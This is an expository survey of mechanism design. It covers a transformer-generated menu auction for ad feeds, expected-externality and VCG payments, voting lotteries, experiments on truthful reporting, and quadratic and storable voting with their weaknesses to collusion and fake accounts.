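In *MIRT* (2026), Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues at Meta and the University of Illinois Chicago study feeds that mix advertisements with ordinary posts. An option is a complete ordered feed. In their main test, each feed has 24 places, filled with 18 posts and six of ten competing advertisements, so there are about 10^26 possible feeds. The only private information is what a click is worth to each advertiser.

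How many clicks an advertisement gets depends on what appears around it. An advertisement for outdoor equipment does better just below a friend's hiking post. If a higher bid moved it to the top, away from that post, it could get fewer clicks, so the advertiser would have a reason to bid less than a click is worth to them.

*MIRT* avoids this with a fixed list, like the fast auctions that choose from a short list of allocations. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, proposes between 32 and 512 feeds using information about the user, posts and advertisements, but not the bids. The platform then picks the feed with the highest total value and charges VCG payments calculated over the list. The total includes the posts' value to the user, which acts as an offset for each feed, and every advertiser has a weight of 1.

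Elahi and colleagues train the network to maximise the value of the best feed on the list, averaged over simulated bids. A list of feeds that suit different bids therefore does better than 32 variations on one good feed.

CGA and NGA, two earlier learned auctions, rearrange the feed in response to bids and use a regret penalty that discourages lying but does not rule it out. With a list of 256 feeds, *MIRT* reached a total value of 32.5, compared with 31.1 for each of the other two. Its payments came to 2.8, against 3.1 for CGA and 2.4 for NGA. By lying, advertisers could have raised their gains by about 10% under CGA and 11% under NGA, but not at all under *MIRT*. *MIRT* also slightly beat a search that used the bids directly, which reached 32.2 but had no suitable payments.

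These results come from a simulation with 50,000 artificial users and an assumed formula for how neighbouring posts affect clicks. Elahi and colleagues also had to rebuild CGA and NGA to fit their setting, so the originals might do better on the data they were designed for.

Each advertiser has only one private number, so a feed auction can also be strategy-proof without a fixed list, as long as an advertisement's expected clicks never fall when its bid rises. This is hard to guarantee for every possible bid if a network takes the bids as input. A network that never receives the bids only has to produce a good list.

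## Honesty that pays only on average

Under VCG, the money people pay has to leave the group, because handing it back can give them a reason to lie. A planner can keep the money inside the group by accepting a weaker guarantee, under which honest reporting gives each person the best result on average, as long as the others are honest and everyone knows how likely the others' possible values are. Economists call this Bayesian incentive compatibility.

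### Paying people for their expected effect on others

Suppose Ana and Ben must decide whether to build a shed in a garden they share. After its cost, the shed is worth either 4 or −3 to each of them, independently and with equal probability. They build it if its total value is positive, that is, unless both value it at −3.

Kenneth Arrow published the expected-externality mechanism in 1979, as did Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet. It pays each person the average effect their report has on the others, and the others cover the cost. If Ana reports 4, the pair always build the shed, which is worth 0.5 to Ben on average. If she reports −3, they build it only when Ben reports 4, which is worth 2 to him on average. So Ben pays her 0.5 if she reports 4 and 2 if she reports −3, and she pays him by the same rule.

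| Ana's value | Ben's value | Shed | Net payment | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Yes | None | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | −3 | Yes | Ana pays Ben 1.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| −3 | 4 | Yes | Ben pays Ana 1.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| −3 | −3 | No | None | 0 | 0 |

The budget balances in every row because money moves only between Ana and Ben. If Ana values the shed at 4 and reports honestly, her utility averages 3.25. If she reports −3 instead, she gets the shed and a payment of 1.5 when Ben wants it, and nothing when he doesn't, so her utility averages 2.75.

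With any number of options, honesty is best for the same reason as under VCG, except that Ana's payment reflects Ben's average value for the result instead of the value he reports. In larger groups, everyone else contributes equally to each person's payment.

### Why VCG cannot balance its budget

If Ana and Ben used VCG and only Ana wanted the shed, she would pay 3, the amount Ben loses from it. The shed is worth 1 to them together, but neither of them receives the 3 she pays, so they end up 2 worse off than with no shed.

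Adding amounts that depend only on the other person's report can't make the payments always cancel. If values can be any number, every strategy-proof scheme for this rule gives each person the other's value for the chosen option, plus such an amount. The payments cancel only if the total value of the chosen option is always the sum of two numbers, one depending only on Ana's report and the other only on Ben's. The totals for (4, 4) and (−3, −3) would then have the same sum as the totals for (4, −3) and (−3, 4), but the first sum is 8 + 0 = 8 and the second is 1 + 1 = 2. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that the same problem arises in larger groups if people can value the options in any way.

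The budget imbalance can disappear when values are restricted. Suppose three residents have favourite park sizes of 2, 4 and 9 hectares, and each loses the square of the distance between their favourite and the size chosen. The best size is the average, 5 hectares. Charge each resident the other two's combined loss, minus two thirds of the squared distance between the other two's favourites. The first resident pays 0.33, the third pays 7.33 and the second receives 7.67, so the payments sum to zero apart from rounding. This works because the total loss is a sum of terms that each involve only two people, so each term can go into the third person's payment. It fails with two residents because there is no third person.

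### What the planner must know

To work out the payments, the planner must know how likely each value is, and the participants must agree on those probabilities. Suppose Ana values the shed at 4 and believes that Ben will report 4 with probability q. On average, honesty gives her 2.5 + 1.5q and claiming −3 gives her 5.5q, so she lies if q is above 0.625. VCG needs no such estimate. Börgers and Smith (2011) point out in *Robust Mechanism Design and Dominant Strategy Voting Rules* that people often design voting schemes long before anyone knows where they will be used, so it seems unwise to build in assumptions about what voters believe.

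The mechanism can also leave people worse off than if the group had done nothing. Someone who values the shed at −3 loses 0.75 on average. No other balanced payments would prevent such losses here. A person who values the shed at 4 could claim −3 and still get it half the time, and it is worth 7 more to them than to someone who values it at −3. For honesty to be best, their average utility must therefore be at least 3.5 higher than that person's. Because payments balance, Ana's and Ben's average utilities, taken over both values, must add up to 2.5, the average total value of the decision. Their average utilities when they value the shed at −3 must then add up to −1 or less, so at least one of them loses. Hoffmann and Renes trace the general result to Myerson and Satterthwaite, who showed in 1983 that when preferences are private, there may be no efficient rule that everybody prefers to leaving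 things as they are.

### Does the weaker guarantee allow more rules?

Requiring honesty to pay only on average allows more rules, but the extra rules may not give anyone a better result on average. Suppose Ana and Ben build the shed only if their reports are the same. When Ben reports −3, a rise in Ana's value from −3 to 4 stops them from building, which violates weak monotonicity, so no payments can make the rule strategy-proof. On average, however, they build half the time whatever Ana reports, so she has no reason to lie, even without payments. A coin toss that ignores both reports gives each of them the same average utility and is strategy-proof.

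Gershkov and others proved in 2013 that such a replacement always exists if a single number describes each person's values, these numbers are independent, and utility rises linearly with the number. The replacement gives each person the same average utility at each of their possible values and keeps average total value the same. It may have to use lotteries, like the coin toss. *Wherefore BIC = DIC?* (Whitmeyer, 2026) builds on this theorem.

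For the shed, VCG with a fixed refund of 0.75 to each person gives the same average results as the expected-externality mechanism. Someone who values the shed at 4 gets 3.25 on average, and someone who values it at −3 gets −0.75. But the VCG budget balances only on average. An outsider must put in 1.5 when Ana and Ben agree, and collects 1.5 when they disagree. In this example, requiring honesty to be best only on average makes it possible to balance the budget every time without changing anyone's average result.

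Whitmeyer shows exactly when a replacement is certain to exist, whatever the options, the number of people and the probabilities of their values. A person of type t must value each result x at

u(t, x) = M(t) f(x) + m(t) + g(x).

People's preferences over results differ only through a single number M(t), which is multiplied by a scale f(x) that is the same for everybody. Bidders for one painting satisfy this condition, as do advertisers whose only private information is what a click is worth to them, but people who can value three options independently do not.

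In Whitmeyer's counterexample, two people with opposed interests choose among three options, here a park, a library and a pool. Each person has three equally likely sets of values for the park, library and pool, listed in that order.

| | Ben: 0, 0, 0 | Ben: 0, −1, −2 | Ben: 0, 1, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: 0, 0, 0 | Park | Park | Library |
| Ana: 0, 1, 2 | Pool | Park | Library (Ana pays 2) |
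| Ana: 0, −1, 1 | Pool | Park | Park (Ana pays 1, Ben pays 2) |

The rule always picks an option with the highest total value, which averages 2/3. Honesty is best on average, though not in every case. If Ana's values were 0, 1, 2 and she knew Ben's were 0, 1, −1, she would claim to be indifferent and get the library for free instead of paying 2. But she doesn't know Ben's values, and with the same lie she would lose the pool when he is indifferent.

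Any strategy-proof mechanism that gives both people the same average utilities reaches a total of at most 5/9, even if it uses lotteries. VCG also reaches 2/3, but it divides the gains differently. The planner's average revenue here is 5/9, and a strategy-proof replacement could collect no more than 4/9. The weaker guarantee, that honesty is best on average, is therefore valuable to a planner who is sure of the probabilities and cares about revenue or who gets what.

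A planner who is unsure what people believe about each other gains much less from requiring honesty to pay only on average. Börgers and Smith describe work by Bergemann and Morris on mechanisms that must work whatever those beliefs are. If each person's utility depends on the chosen option and their own payment, as it does with quasi-linear utility, a rule that meets this requirement can also be made strategy-proof.

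### Lotteries and values in a straight line

Someone who doesn't know the others' reports faces a lottery even if the rule itself never uses chance. This limits the kinds of preferences that planners can handle easily. Kartik and Kleiner's *Convex Choice* (2024) studies preferences for which, if two types of person would choose the same thing from a menu, so would every type between them. Apart from complications with ties, this is exactly the property that lets a planner rule out gains from large lies by checking only small ones along the line between any two types.

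If the property must hold for lotteries too, then under some technical conditions either one number describes people's preferences, or utility has the affine form

u(a, θ) = v(a) · θ + w(a),

where θ is a list of numbers describing the person. "Affine" here refers to one person's utility and not to the rule for the group. Roberts' setting already has this form, since θ can simply be the person's list of values for the options. Kartik and Kleiner suggest that when lotteries matter, problems outside it are unlikely to be tractable in general. Whitmeyer's counterexample has the affine form as well, so the form makes honesty easier to check but does not guarantee a strategy-proof replacement.

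### Voting by lottery

Without payments, chance allows a few more strategy-proof rules than dictatorship. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) gives two examples. In one, the organiser draws a ballot at random and adopts its first choice. In the other, the organiser collects the ballots, draws two options at random and adopts the one ranked higher on more ballots.

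Gibbard proved that if voters rank the options without ties, every strategy-proof voting lottery is a random mixture of schemes in which only one voter's ballot can affect the result and schemes in which only two fixed options can win. If there are at least three options and the lottery must never pick an option that everyone ranks below another, the only strategy-proof lotteries are random dictatorships, in which each voter has a fixed chance of being the dictator. Gibbard considered these mixtures "grossly defective" as ways of making community decisions.

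Suppose Ana values A at 1, C at 0.9 and B at 0, while Ben values B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0. A random ballot gives each of them 0.5 on average and never picks C, which would give both 0.9. Letting voters report how strongly they feel doesn't help. Börgers and Smith recount Aanund Hylland's 1980 proof that a strategy-proof rule must still be a random dictatorship if it always adopts an option that everyone likes best.

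Börgers and Smith then allow two voters' best strategies to depend on their beliefs. If each voter judges the result by their own beliefs before learning the other's preferences, some voting procedures never give either voter less than random dictatorship does, and sometimes give more. But if we judge by the voters' actual preferences, no procedure always does at least as well as random dictatorship and sometimes better, even if we compare only the sum of the two utilities.

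### Lotteries with payments

With payments, a randomised rule can make honesty best on average without being a mixture of strategy-proof deterministic rules. Suppose a town choosing among three options offers only three lotteries, each a coin toss between two of the options. The rule picks the lottery with the highest total value, which is always a toss between the two best options. VCG charges then make honesty best for people who care only about their average result.

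No mixture of deterministic strategy-proof rules does the same. To do so, every rule in the mixture would have to avoid ever picking the option with the lowest total. By Roberts' theorem, such a rule can exclude at most one of the three options, and it must pick any other option that is far enough ahead. Averaged over the three options, a mixture would therefore pick a far-ahead option at least two thirds of the time, whereas the coin toss picks it only half the time.

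There seems to be no counterpart of Roberts' formula that covers all these rules. Even testing a single rule is harder than it is for deterministic rules, where comparing pairs of reports is often enough. Kartik and Kleiner extend this test to more kinds of preferences, but only for rules with finitely many outcomes. A randomised rule can have infinitely many, because the chances in a lottery can vary continuously.

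### Are people honest when it is their best policy?

Laboratory tests suggest that many people are not. Most of these tests use the pivotal mechanism, which applies VCG, with the charges from the first section, to a single project that the group either builds or doesn't. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, ran simple direct tests and found that honest reports were rare. They wrote that they did "not believe that the pivot mechanism warrants further practical consideration".

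Kawagoe and Mori (2001) thought the difficulty was seeing why honesty is best. In any given situation, some lies do as well as the truth, because a lie that doesn't change the decision doesn't change the liar's payoff. People can discover that only the truth is always best by considering everything the others might do. Just under 20% of participants were honest when they saw only the rules, compared with nearly half when they also received a table of the payoffs from every combination of reports.

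Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006), in *Secure Implementation Experiments*, went further and showed people only the payoff tables, not the rules. Saijo and Yamato (2007), in *セキュア遂行*, describe the design. Half of the sessions ran in Tokyo in 1998 and half at Purdue University in 2003. Each session had 20 participants, who met a different partner in each of eight or ten rounds. A project was worth −6 to one partner and 8 to the other, so they should have built it.

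In 90 of the 180 pairs, both partners chose a report equivalent to the truth. Another 60 misreported in ways that still led to the right decision, and 30 didn't build the project. Some of the misreporting may have been sensible, because when both partners are honest, the second pays a charge of 6 that neither gets back, and together they end up 4 worse off than if they had built nothing.

The second set of sessions used a choice on a scale, like the park sizes above, with favourite levels of 12 and 17. The level was the average of the two reports, and each person paid the other's loss, calculated from the other's report. The payoff of the person whose favourite was 12 works out at

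−[(own report − 12)² + (other's report − 12)²] / 2.

A lie of 3 therefore lowers the liar's payoff by 4.5 whatever the partner does, before rounding and rescaling in the payoff table. Here 146 of the 180 pairs, or 81%, were honest. The comparison suggests that people settle on honest reports more easily when every lie lowers their payoff. But Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) proved that this can't be arranged in general. If there are finitely many options and people may value them in any way, every strategy-proof mechanism that picks the option with the highest total value also has equilibria with other outcomes, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own report.

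Healy tested VCG with a public good that could take many levels, and about half of all decisions were honest, so a scale doesn't always bring honesty up to 81%. Participants behaved much as if they were choosing the best reply to the others' average behaviour over the last few rounds. All these people had an easier task than users of the expected-externality mechanism would, because their best report didn't depend on how honest the others were.

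Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness, in 2017. Kawagoe (2022), in *行動メカニズム・デザインに関する概説*, explains it with a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values an item at $10 might win it for $8 by bidding $11, and might get nothing by bidding $10. Bidding honestly is still best, but seeing this requires comparing the two bids against the same rival bids. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, for any lie, the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of the lie, from the point where honesty and the lie first lead to different moves.

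Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) tested this idea on a rationing problem without payments. An obviously strategy-proof procedure did no better than simply asking people for their preferences. Showing people provisional results while they could still change their reports helped greatly. Advice may help too, since Kawagoe mentions an experiment in which more people bid honestly in a second-price auction after being told that this was their best strategy.

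Tideman and Tullock pointed out that VCG is vulnerable to collusion, but this may be less of a problem when people cannot talk. In *The pivotal mechanism revisited*, Feri and colleagues (2013) let groups choose among several options, some of which set one subgroup against the other. Everyone knew everyone else's preferences, and one subgroup had a simple way to collude. Without communication, there was little evidence that its members did so.

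## Quadratic voting and quadratic transfers

Unlike the expected-externality mechanism, quadratic voting does not need a planner who knows how likely each value is. Members of the group buy votes, with n votes costing n², and the option with more votes wins. It is not strategy-proof, because the best number of votes to buy depends on what others do. But in large groups it almost always picks the option with the highest total value, under assumptions economists have worked out.

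### What a vote is worth

Suppose the town must choose between the park and the library, with the values from the first section. Each resident believes that one more vote raises the chance of getting their way by 20 percentage points, and that a fraction of a vote raises it in proportion.

| | Lead for the park over the library | Votes for the park | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
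| Ben | −7 | −0.7 | 0.49 |
| Chen | −1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| Total | −2 | −0.2 | 0.86 |

To Ana, another hundredth of a vote is worth 0.01 × 0.2 × 6 = 0.012. If she has already bought 0.5 votes, it costs 0.51² − 0.5² = 0.0101, so she buys it. If she has bought 0.7, it costs 0.0141, which is more than it is worth to her. She stops at 0.6, where marginal cost and benefit are equal. In general, a person with a lead of d who thinks that a vote adds q to the chance of winning buys qd/2 votes. If q is the same for everyone, votes are proportional to leads, so the vote total has the same sign as the total lead and the library wins, as it should.

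Other prices do not have this effect. If every vote cost 1, Ana and Ben would gain more than 1 from each vote and keep buying, while Chen would buy none. If n votes cost n³, the number bought would be proportional to the square root of the lead. Two people with leads of 4 would then outvote one person with a lead of 9 on the other side.

Quadratic voting cannot be strategy-proof because the price depends on what Ana buys, and under a strategy-proof mechanism a person's own report can't change their price for an option. If Ana knew that the other two would buy a total of 0.8 votes against the park, she would buy 0.81 for about 0.66, since the park is worth 6 more to her than the library. The park would win, although the library is worth 2 more to the town. If she knew that the park would win without her, she would buy nothing.

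### Large groups and rare extremists

Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, test the idea that everyone's vote has the same chance of being decisive. They trace quadratic prices for group decisions to Groves and Ledyard, and the argument about proportional votes to Hylland and Zeckhauser. In their model, each of N people has a private value drawn independently from the same bounded distribution, which everyone knows. For mathematical convenience, the outcome shifts smoothly from one option to the other when the vote is nearly tied.

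They proved that, in every equilibrium where people with the same value buy the same number of votes, the share of total value lost to wrong decisions tends to zero as N grows. But the equal-chance premise is false in their model, and how far it is from true depends on how evenly the group is divided.

If the average value is zero, so that neither option has an expected advantage, votes are almost proportional to values. Suppose everyone buys β votes per unit of value. The vote total then varies by an amount proportional to β√N, so the chance of a near tie is proportional to 1/(β√N). Since β is proportional to that chance, β² is proportional to 1/√N. Each person therefore buys half as many votes when the group is 16 times as large.

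The equilibrium can be very different if the group leans towards the park. Suppose the strongest possible opponent would gain 50 from a switch to the library, and so would pay up to 50, which buys about 7 votes. If the park's lead were well below 7 votes, many opponents would find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn it. If the lead were well above 7, nobody would, so a close result would be nearly impossible and the park's supporters would have no reason to buy votes. The lead therefore settles around 7, whether the town has ten thousand residents or a million.

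Almost everyone then buys a tiny number of votes in proportion to their value. But someone at the extreme end of the opposition buys about 7 votes and overturns the result alone. Lalley and Weyl call such people extremists. Their votes are far more likely to be decisive than anyone else's, so they don't buy in proportion to their value. The decision is still usually right because extremists are so rare. The chance that the group contains one is roughly proportional to 1/N.

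### Three or more options

Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, extend the scheme to any number of options. Each person can cast votes for or against every option. Casting *a* votes on an option costs *ca*², where the planner sets the price *c*, and the others share the payment equally. A lottery then picks an option, with chances proportional to *e* raised to each option's vote total. For example, totals of 2, 1 and 0 give chances of 67%, 24% and 9%.

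Let Q_j be option j's chance of being chosen. A person whose value for option j is u_j does best by casting

a_j = (1/2c) Σ_k (u_j − u_k) E[Q_j Q_k]

votes on it, where the sum runs over the other options and E is the average given what the person knows. The product Q_j Q_k measures how much a vote shifts the chance between j and k. If it is about the same for every pair, a person's votes are proportional to their value for each option minus their average value.

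| Value minus own average | Park | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5.33 | −0.67 | −4.67 |
| Ben | −3.33 | 3.67 | −0.33 |
| Chen | −2.67 | −1.67 | 4.33 |
| Total | −0.67 | 1.33 | −0.67 |

The library comes first, as it does when we add up values. But if c is 5 and the residents know each other's values, they cast only about a thirtieth of a vote per unit in this table, and the result is close to an even lottery. The next table shows what happens if we add equal numbers of people with Ana's, Ben's and Chen's values to the town.

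| Residents | Library's chance | Ana's payment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 0.27 |
| 300 | 89% | 0.008 |
| 30,000 | 99.8% | 0.000004 |

Eguia and colleagues prove this in general. As the group grows, the chance of picking the option with the highest total value tends to 1, and each person's payment tends to zero. This holds in every symmetric equilibrium, even though people know only the distribution of the others' values. The proof assumes that values lie between 0 and 1 and are independent draws from one distribution, and that the options have different average values. For each option, there must also be some chance that a person cares about almost nothing else.

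In the paper's example, 300 people choose among three options. Each person values them at either 3, 2 and 0 or 0, 2 and 3, and the two types are almost equally common. The middle option has the highest total value. It wins with a probability above 96% under the paper's mechanism, but never if everyone votes for their favourite.

The result requires that people can vote against options. If they could only vote in favour, they would use their votes on whichever two options they expected to lead, and any two options could become the front runners. When people can also vote against options, the option with the lowest average value attracts more opposition than support, because almost any alternative is better on average. The best option attracts more support than opposition, so it becomes much more likely to win than the worst. Votes on the middle option then depend mainly on how it compares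 with the best one, and on balance people vote against it too.

In the limit, quadratic transfers therefore reach the choice that Roberts' theorem requires of a strategy-proof rule that treats all people and all options alike. They don't need VCG payments, and they always keep the money inside the group. Eguia and colleagues mention an older way to balance the budget, which is to run VCG without one member and give that member all the money collected, but this may charge some people more than they can afford.

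In exchange, the planner gives up the guarantee that one way of voting is best whatever the others do. The voters need information about values and beliefs, although the planner does not. If people who favour a worse option also overestimate how much their votes matter, they can overturn the right choice. Mistakes that everybody shares do less harm in the 300-person example, where the middle option wins more than 57% of the time even if all voters wrongly believe that nearly everyone is of the same type.

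### Decisions that also need forecasts

Sometimes a choice affects outsiders, and the members have information about how much. For such cases, *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) adds a forecasting stage. Members first use a prediction market, or a similar betting scheme that pays for accuracy, to forecast each option's effect on outsiders' welfare, for example through carbon emissions. They then vote by quadratic transfers, and the mechanism adds synthetic voters whose values match the forecasts.

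If the forecast value of the pool to outsiders is 5, the mechanism could add one voter with values of 0, 0 and 5. This works like an offset in an affine maximizer, except that the group, rather than the planner, estimates it.

Members could abuse the combination by distorting a forecast to help their favourite option, or by voting for an option because their bets on it would pay well. To prevent the second abuse, the mechanism adjusts the payments for accuracy so that a forecaster's average reward does not depend on which option is likely to win. This requires every option to have some chance of being chosen, which the lottery ensures. Distorted forecasts remain possible, but a large betting scheme makes big distortions cost more than any member could gain from them.

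For two options, Monroe and Waggoner prove that the result reaches at least this share of the highest possible welfare:

1 − 2α/T − (4/T)^(2/5).

Here T is the total welfare from the best option divided by the largest value that any member places on an option. The number α limits how far forecasts can stray, in units of that largest value. With T = 10,000 and α = 10, the share is at least 95%. Neither stage is exactly truthful, though the forecasts come close. The theorem also assumes that the mechanism keeps the voting payments and has enough information to cast the synthetic votes well. With m options and no assumptions about how values are distributed, the only proven guarantee for quadratic transfers is 1/m of the highest total.

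### Credits instead of money

A town may not want to sell votes for money. Under fixed-budget quadratic voting, everyone receives the same number of credits to spend across several yes-or-no questions. With 100 credits, a person can cast 10 votes on one question or 5 on each of four. Someone who values getting their way at 6 on one question and 8 on another does best with 6 and 8 votes, which use 36 + 64 = 100 credits, provided a vote is equally likely to be decisive on both.

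A person with values of 60 and 80 would cast the same votes. Credits are worthless outside the vote, so they can show which questions matter most to a person but not whether that person cares more than somebody else. Casella and Sanchez, in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, note that nobody had analysed the equilibria of quadratic voting with credits on several questions. The scheme is efficient in a simple model where people believe each vote has a constant effect.

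Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, define a version of quadratic voting for a single choice among several options, where voters can vote for or against each one. They show that a voter can sometimes gain by casting more votes for another option than for their true favourite.

Storable votes, proposed by the economist Alessandra Casella, are simpler. In the version for large elections, each person has one ordinary vote per question and one bonus vote to add wherever they like. People usually do best to add it to the question they care about most. Casella and Sanchez give a formula for the benefit when nobody knows in advance which side has more support. If there are four questions and the strength of people's feelings is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, storable votes improve on a coin toss by 12% more than majority voting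 does.

Hortala-Vallve (2004), in *Qualitative Voting*, studied a similar scheme in which people divide a fixed number of votes among the issues. For two people with opposite views on two issues, it lets each win the issue they care about more. If every strength of feeling is equally likely, no other scheme in which honesty is each person's best strategy on average does better for both people.

### Why credits cannot be strategy-proof

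Hortala-Vallve (2007), in *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions*, proved that a scheme without payments cannot both respond to strength of feeling and be strategy-proof if it also respects unanimity, meaning that an issue passes when everyone wants it and fails when everyone opposes it. The result assumes that people may have any combination of preferences. It holds for any number of issues, even if the scheme uses lotteries.

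We can prove the case of two people and two issues. Suppose Ana wants a park, Ben doesn't, and they also vote on a library. If they agree about the library, unanimity settles it and only the park is in dispute. How strongly they say they feel can't affect the chance that the park is approved, because each would claim whatever strength gave the better result. This chance is therefore fixed, and we call it r if both oppose the library and s if both want it.

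Now suppose that Ana wants both projects and Ben wants neither.

- Someone in Ana's place who opposed the library, but cared almost only about the park, would get the park with chance r by being honest. That person must not gain by copying Ana's report, so the park's chance here is at most r.
- Someone in Ben's place who wanted the library, but cared almost only about stopping the park, would face a chance of s by being honest. That person must not gain by copying Ben's report, so the park's chance here is at least s.

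If Ana opposes the library and Ben wants it, the same reasoning shows that the park's chance is at least r and at most s. Both sets of limits can hold only if r and s are equal, so the park's chance is the same in every case, however strongly Ana and Ben feel.

A strategy-proof scheme is possible without unanimity, and one of Hortala-Vallve's examples amounts to quadratic voting with a lottery. Each of n people has one credit, so the squares of their votes add up to 1. An issue passes with a chance of one half plus the vote total divided by 2n. Each unit of vote adds the same chance, so the equal-chance premise holds, and honest votes are best whatever the others do. But if two people both want the park and the library, and each casts 0.6 for the park and 0.8 for the library, the park passes with a chance of only 80%.

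Another approach is to link many similar decisions. Jackson and Sonnenschein, in *The Linking of Collective Decisions and Efficiency*, require each person's reports to match the frequency of different preferences, so nobody can claim to feel strongly every time. The loss from dishonesty approaches zero as the number of decisions grows. Unlike quadratic voting, this requires the planner to know these frequencies.

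### A survey on four California propositions

In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians online and asked them about four propositions that might appear on that November's ballot. These concerned bilingual education, police reporting of undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure projects. People said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions according to importance. After data cleaning, the sample included 306 people who used storable votes and 313 who used a simplified form of quadratic voting.

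In the quadratic version, people could cast four votes with a weight of 1, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5 or one with a weight of 2. An exact quadratic rule would give weights of 1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2. To encourage careful choices, Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organisation supporting each proposition that passed.

Neither scheme changed any result. The immigration proposition came closest, losing by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting and by 136 to 130 under majority voting. In the storable-votes group, its supporters had given it more points in total, but opponents cast more of the bonus votes. In *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, Casella and Sanchez calculate that majority voting and storable votes each captured 60.4% of the possible gain in that group. On this scale, 0% is what coin tosses would achieve, and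 100% means the side with more points always wins.

One result per group gives little information, so Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new electorates from each group's answers. The table shows averages over four assumptions about how people use their votes, one of which is that they vote as they actually did.

| | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible gain, majority voting | 71% | 94% |
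| Share of the possible gain, new scheme | 85% | 98% |
| Electorates in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |
| Of these, electorates that ended up worse off | 11% | 31% |

None of the differences in average share of the gain is statistically significant. The columns are also hard to compare because majority voting left much less room for improvement in the second group. When Casella and Sanchez pooled the two groups, quadratic voting captured 97% of the possible gain, storable votes 94% and majority voting 89%.

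People didn't always use their votes as the theory recommends. In the quadratic voting group, 40% put everything into one heavy vote, although only 24% should have done so given their points. In the storable votes group, 74% gave the bonus vote to the proposition they had rated most important. In simulations based on people's actual choices, 28% of the electorates with a minority victory were worse off under storable votes, and 36% under quadratic voting. Casella and Sanchez describe earlier laboratory studies of both schemes as promising.

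As an example of credits in use, Eguia and colleagues mention that Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic votes in 2019 to help divide $40 million among competing proposals. They do not assess how well the method worked.

### Wealth

If votes cost money, rich people buy more of them. Georgescu and colleagues reply that the quadratic price weakens this effect, because spending 100 times as much buys only 10 times as many votes. But wealth still counts. If Ana and Ben care equally about the result but a dollar matters four times as much to Ana, Ben buys four times as many votes as she does and spends 16 times as much.

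Eguia and colleagues accept this objection. They show that if people differ in wealth, their scheme picks the option with the highest total willingness to pay, which may not be the one that adds most to people's wellbeing. They do not propose it for elections and think it better suited to large groups that care little about risk, such as shareholders or the 300,000 firms in the US Chamber of Commerce. Giving everyone equal credits removes the influence of wealth, but then someone who cares deeply about every question has no more influence than someone who hardly cares about any.

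### Collusion and shared information

Ten votes cost one person 100, but ten people who buy one vote each pay 10 in total. People with different concerns can also gain by trading votes. If one person buys 4 votes for the park and another buys 4 votes for the library, each pays 16. If each buys 2 votes for each project instead, the totals stay the same and each pays 8. With credits, they could use the savings to cast about 41% more votes.

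Members of a group with shared interests also have a reason to buy more votes than they would alone, because each vote benefits all of them. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, estimates that a secret group of three to seven people with extreme views could spoil the result in an electorate the size of California's. This is hardly better than VCG, where two people are enough. But each member would gain by quietly buying fewer votes than agreed. For the agreement to hold despite this temptation, Weyl estimates that the group would need nearly 100 members when the electorate leans clearly to one side, and the authorities might notice a group that large. These figures come from approximations, not full proofs.

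*Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, calls collusion the main worry even when everyone has the same number of credits. In an online discussion, *quadratic voting and collusion*, one participant replied that interest groups have always supported each other's causes, as the Teamsters union did with the civil rights movement. Another answered that the concern is narrower, because spreading votes over many people avoids the quadratic increase in credits. A secret ballot would make deals between voters harder to enforce, since nobody could check how the others had voted.

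Goodman and Porter (2020), in *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?*, argue that interest groups can distort the result even without such deals, because the information they give members changes how likely those members think their votes are to be decisive. Suppose supporters of a project value it at 60 in total and opponents value stopping it at 40. If the opponents think a vote is twice as likely to be decisive as the supporters do, they buy votes in proportion to 80, against the supporters' 60, and win. Goodman and Porter conclude that quadratic voting is no more likely to be efficient than ordinary voting.

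Weyl had considered a related problem in which nobody knows the distribution of values and people infer from their own preferences how close the vote will be. Those who favour the likely loser then buy too many votes. In his examples the loss was never more than 5% on a scale where 100% means that every decision is wrong, and quadratic voting nearly always beat one person, one vote. His examples do not include organised groups that give their members different information, so they address only part of the objection.

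### Fake accounts

If nobody checks identities, one person can get the same advantage as a colluding group by voting through several accounts. Ana pays 0.36 for 0.6 votes through one account, but only 0.18 if she splits them equally between two. This is a serious problem for online organisations that know their members only by account address. Lenzi (2024), in *An Efficient and Sybil Attack Resistant Voting Mechanism*, notes that these organisations often give people votes in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. Splitting tokens between accounts then gains nothing, but the result depends on wealth rather than on how much people care.

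Lenzi proposes a scheme in which people deposit money on the options and get back an amount that depends on the result. Lenzi assumes that people believe each extra vote has the same effect. Every additional account reduces what all accounts gain from voting, including the cheater's own, and Lenzi concludes that nobody benefits from opening a second one. But this penalty looks too small, because by the paper's formulas a second account divides the gain per account by 1.5, so two accounts together still gain a third more than one would. Checking that each person has only one account avoids the problem, but Lenzi designed the scheme for groups that don't want to check.

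## Combining several groups' reward models

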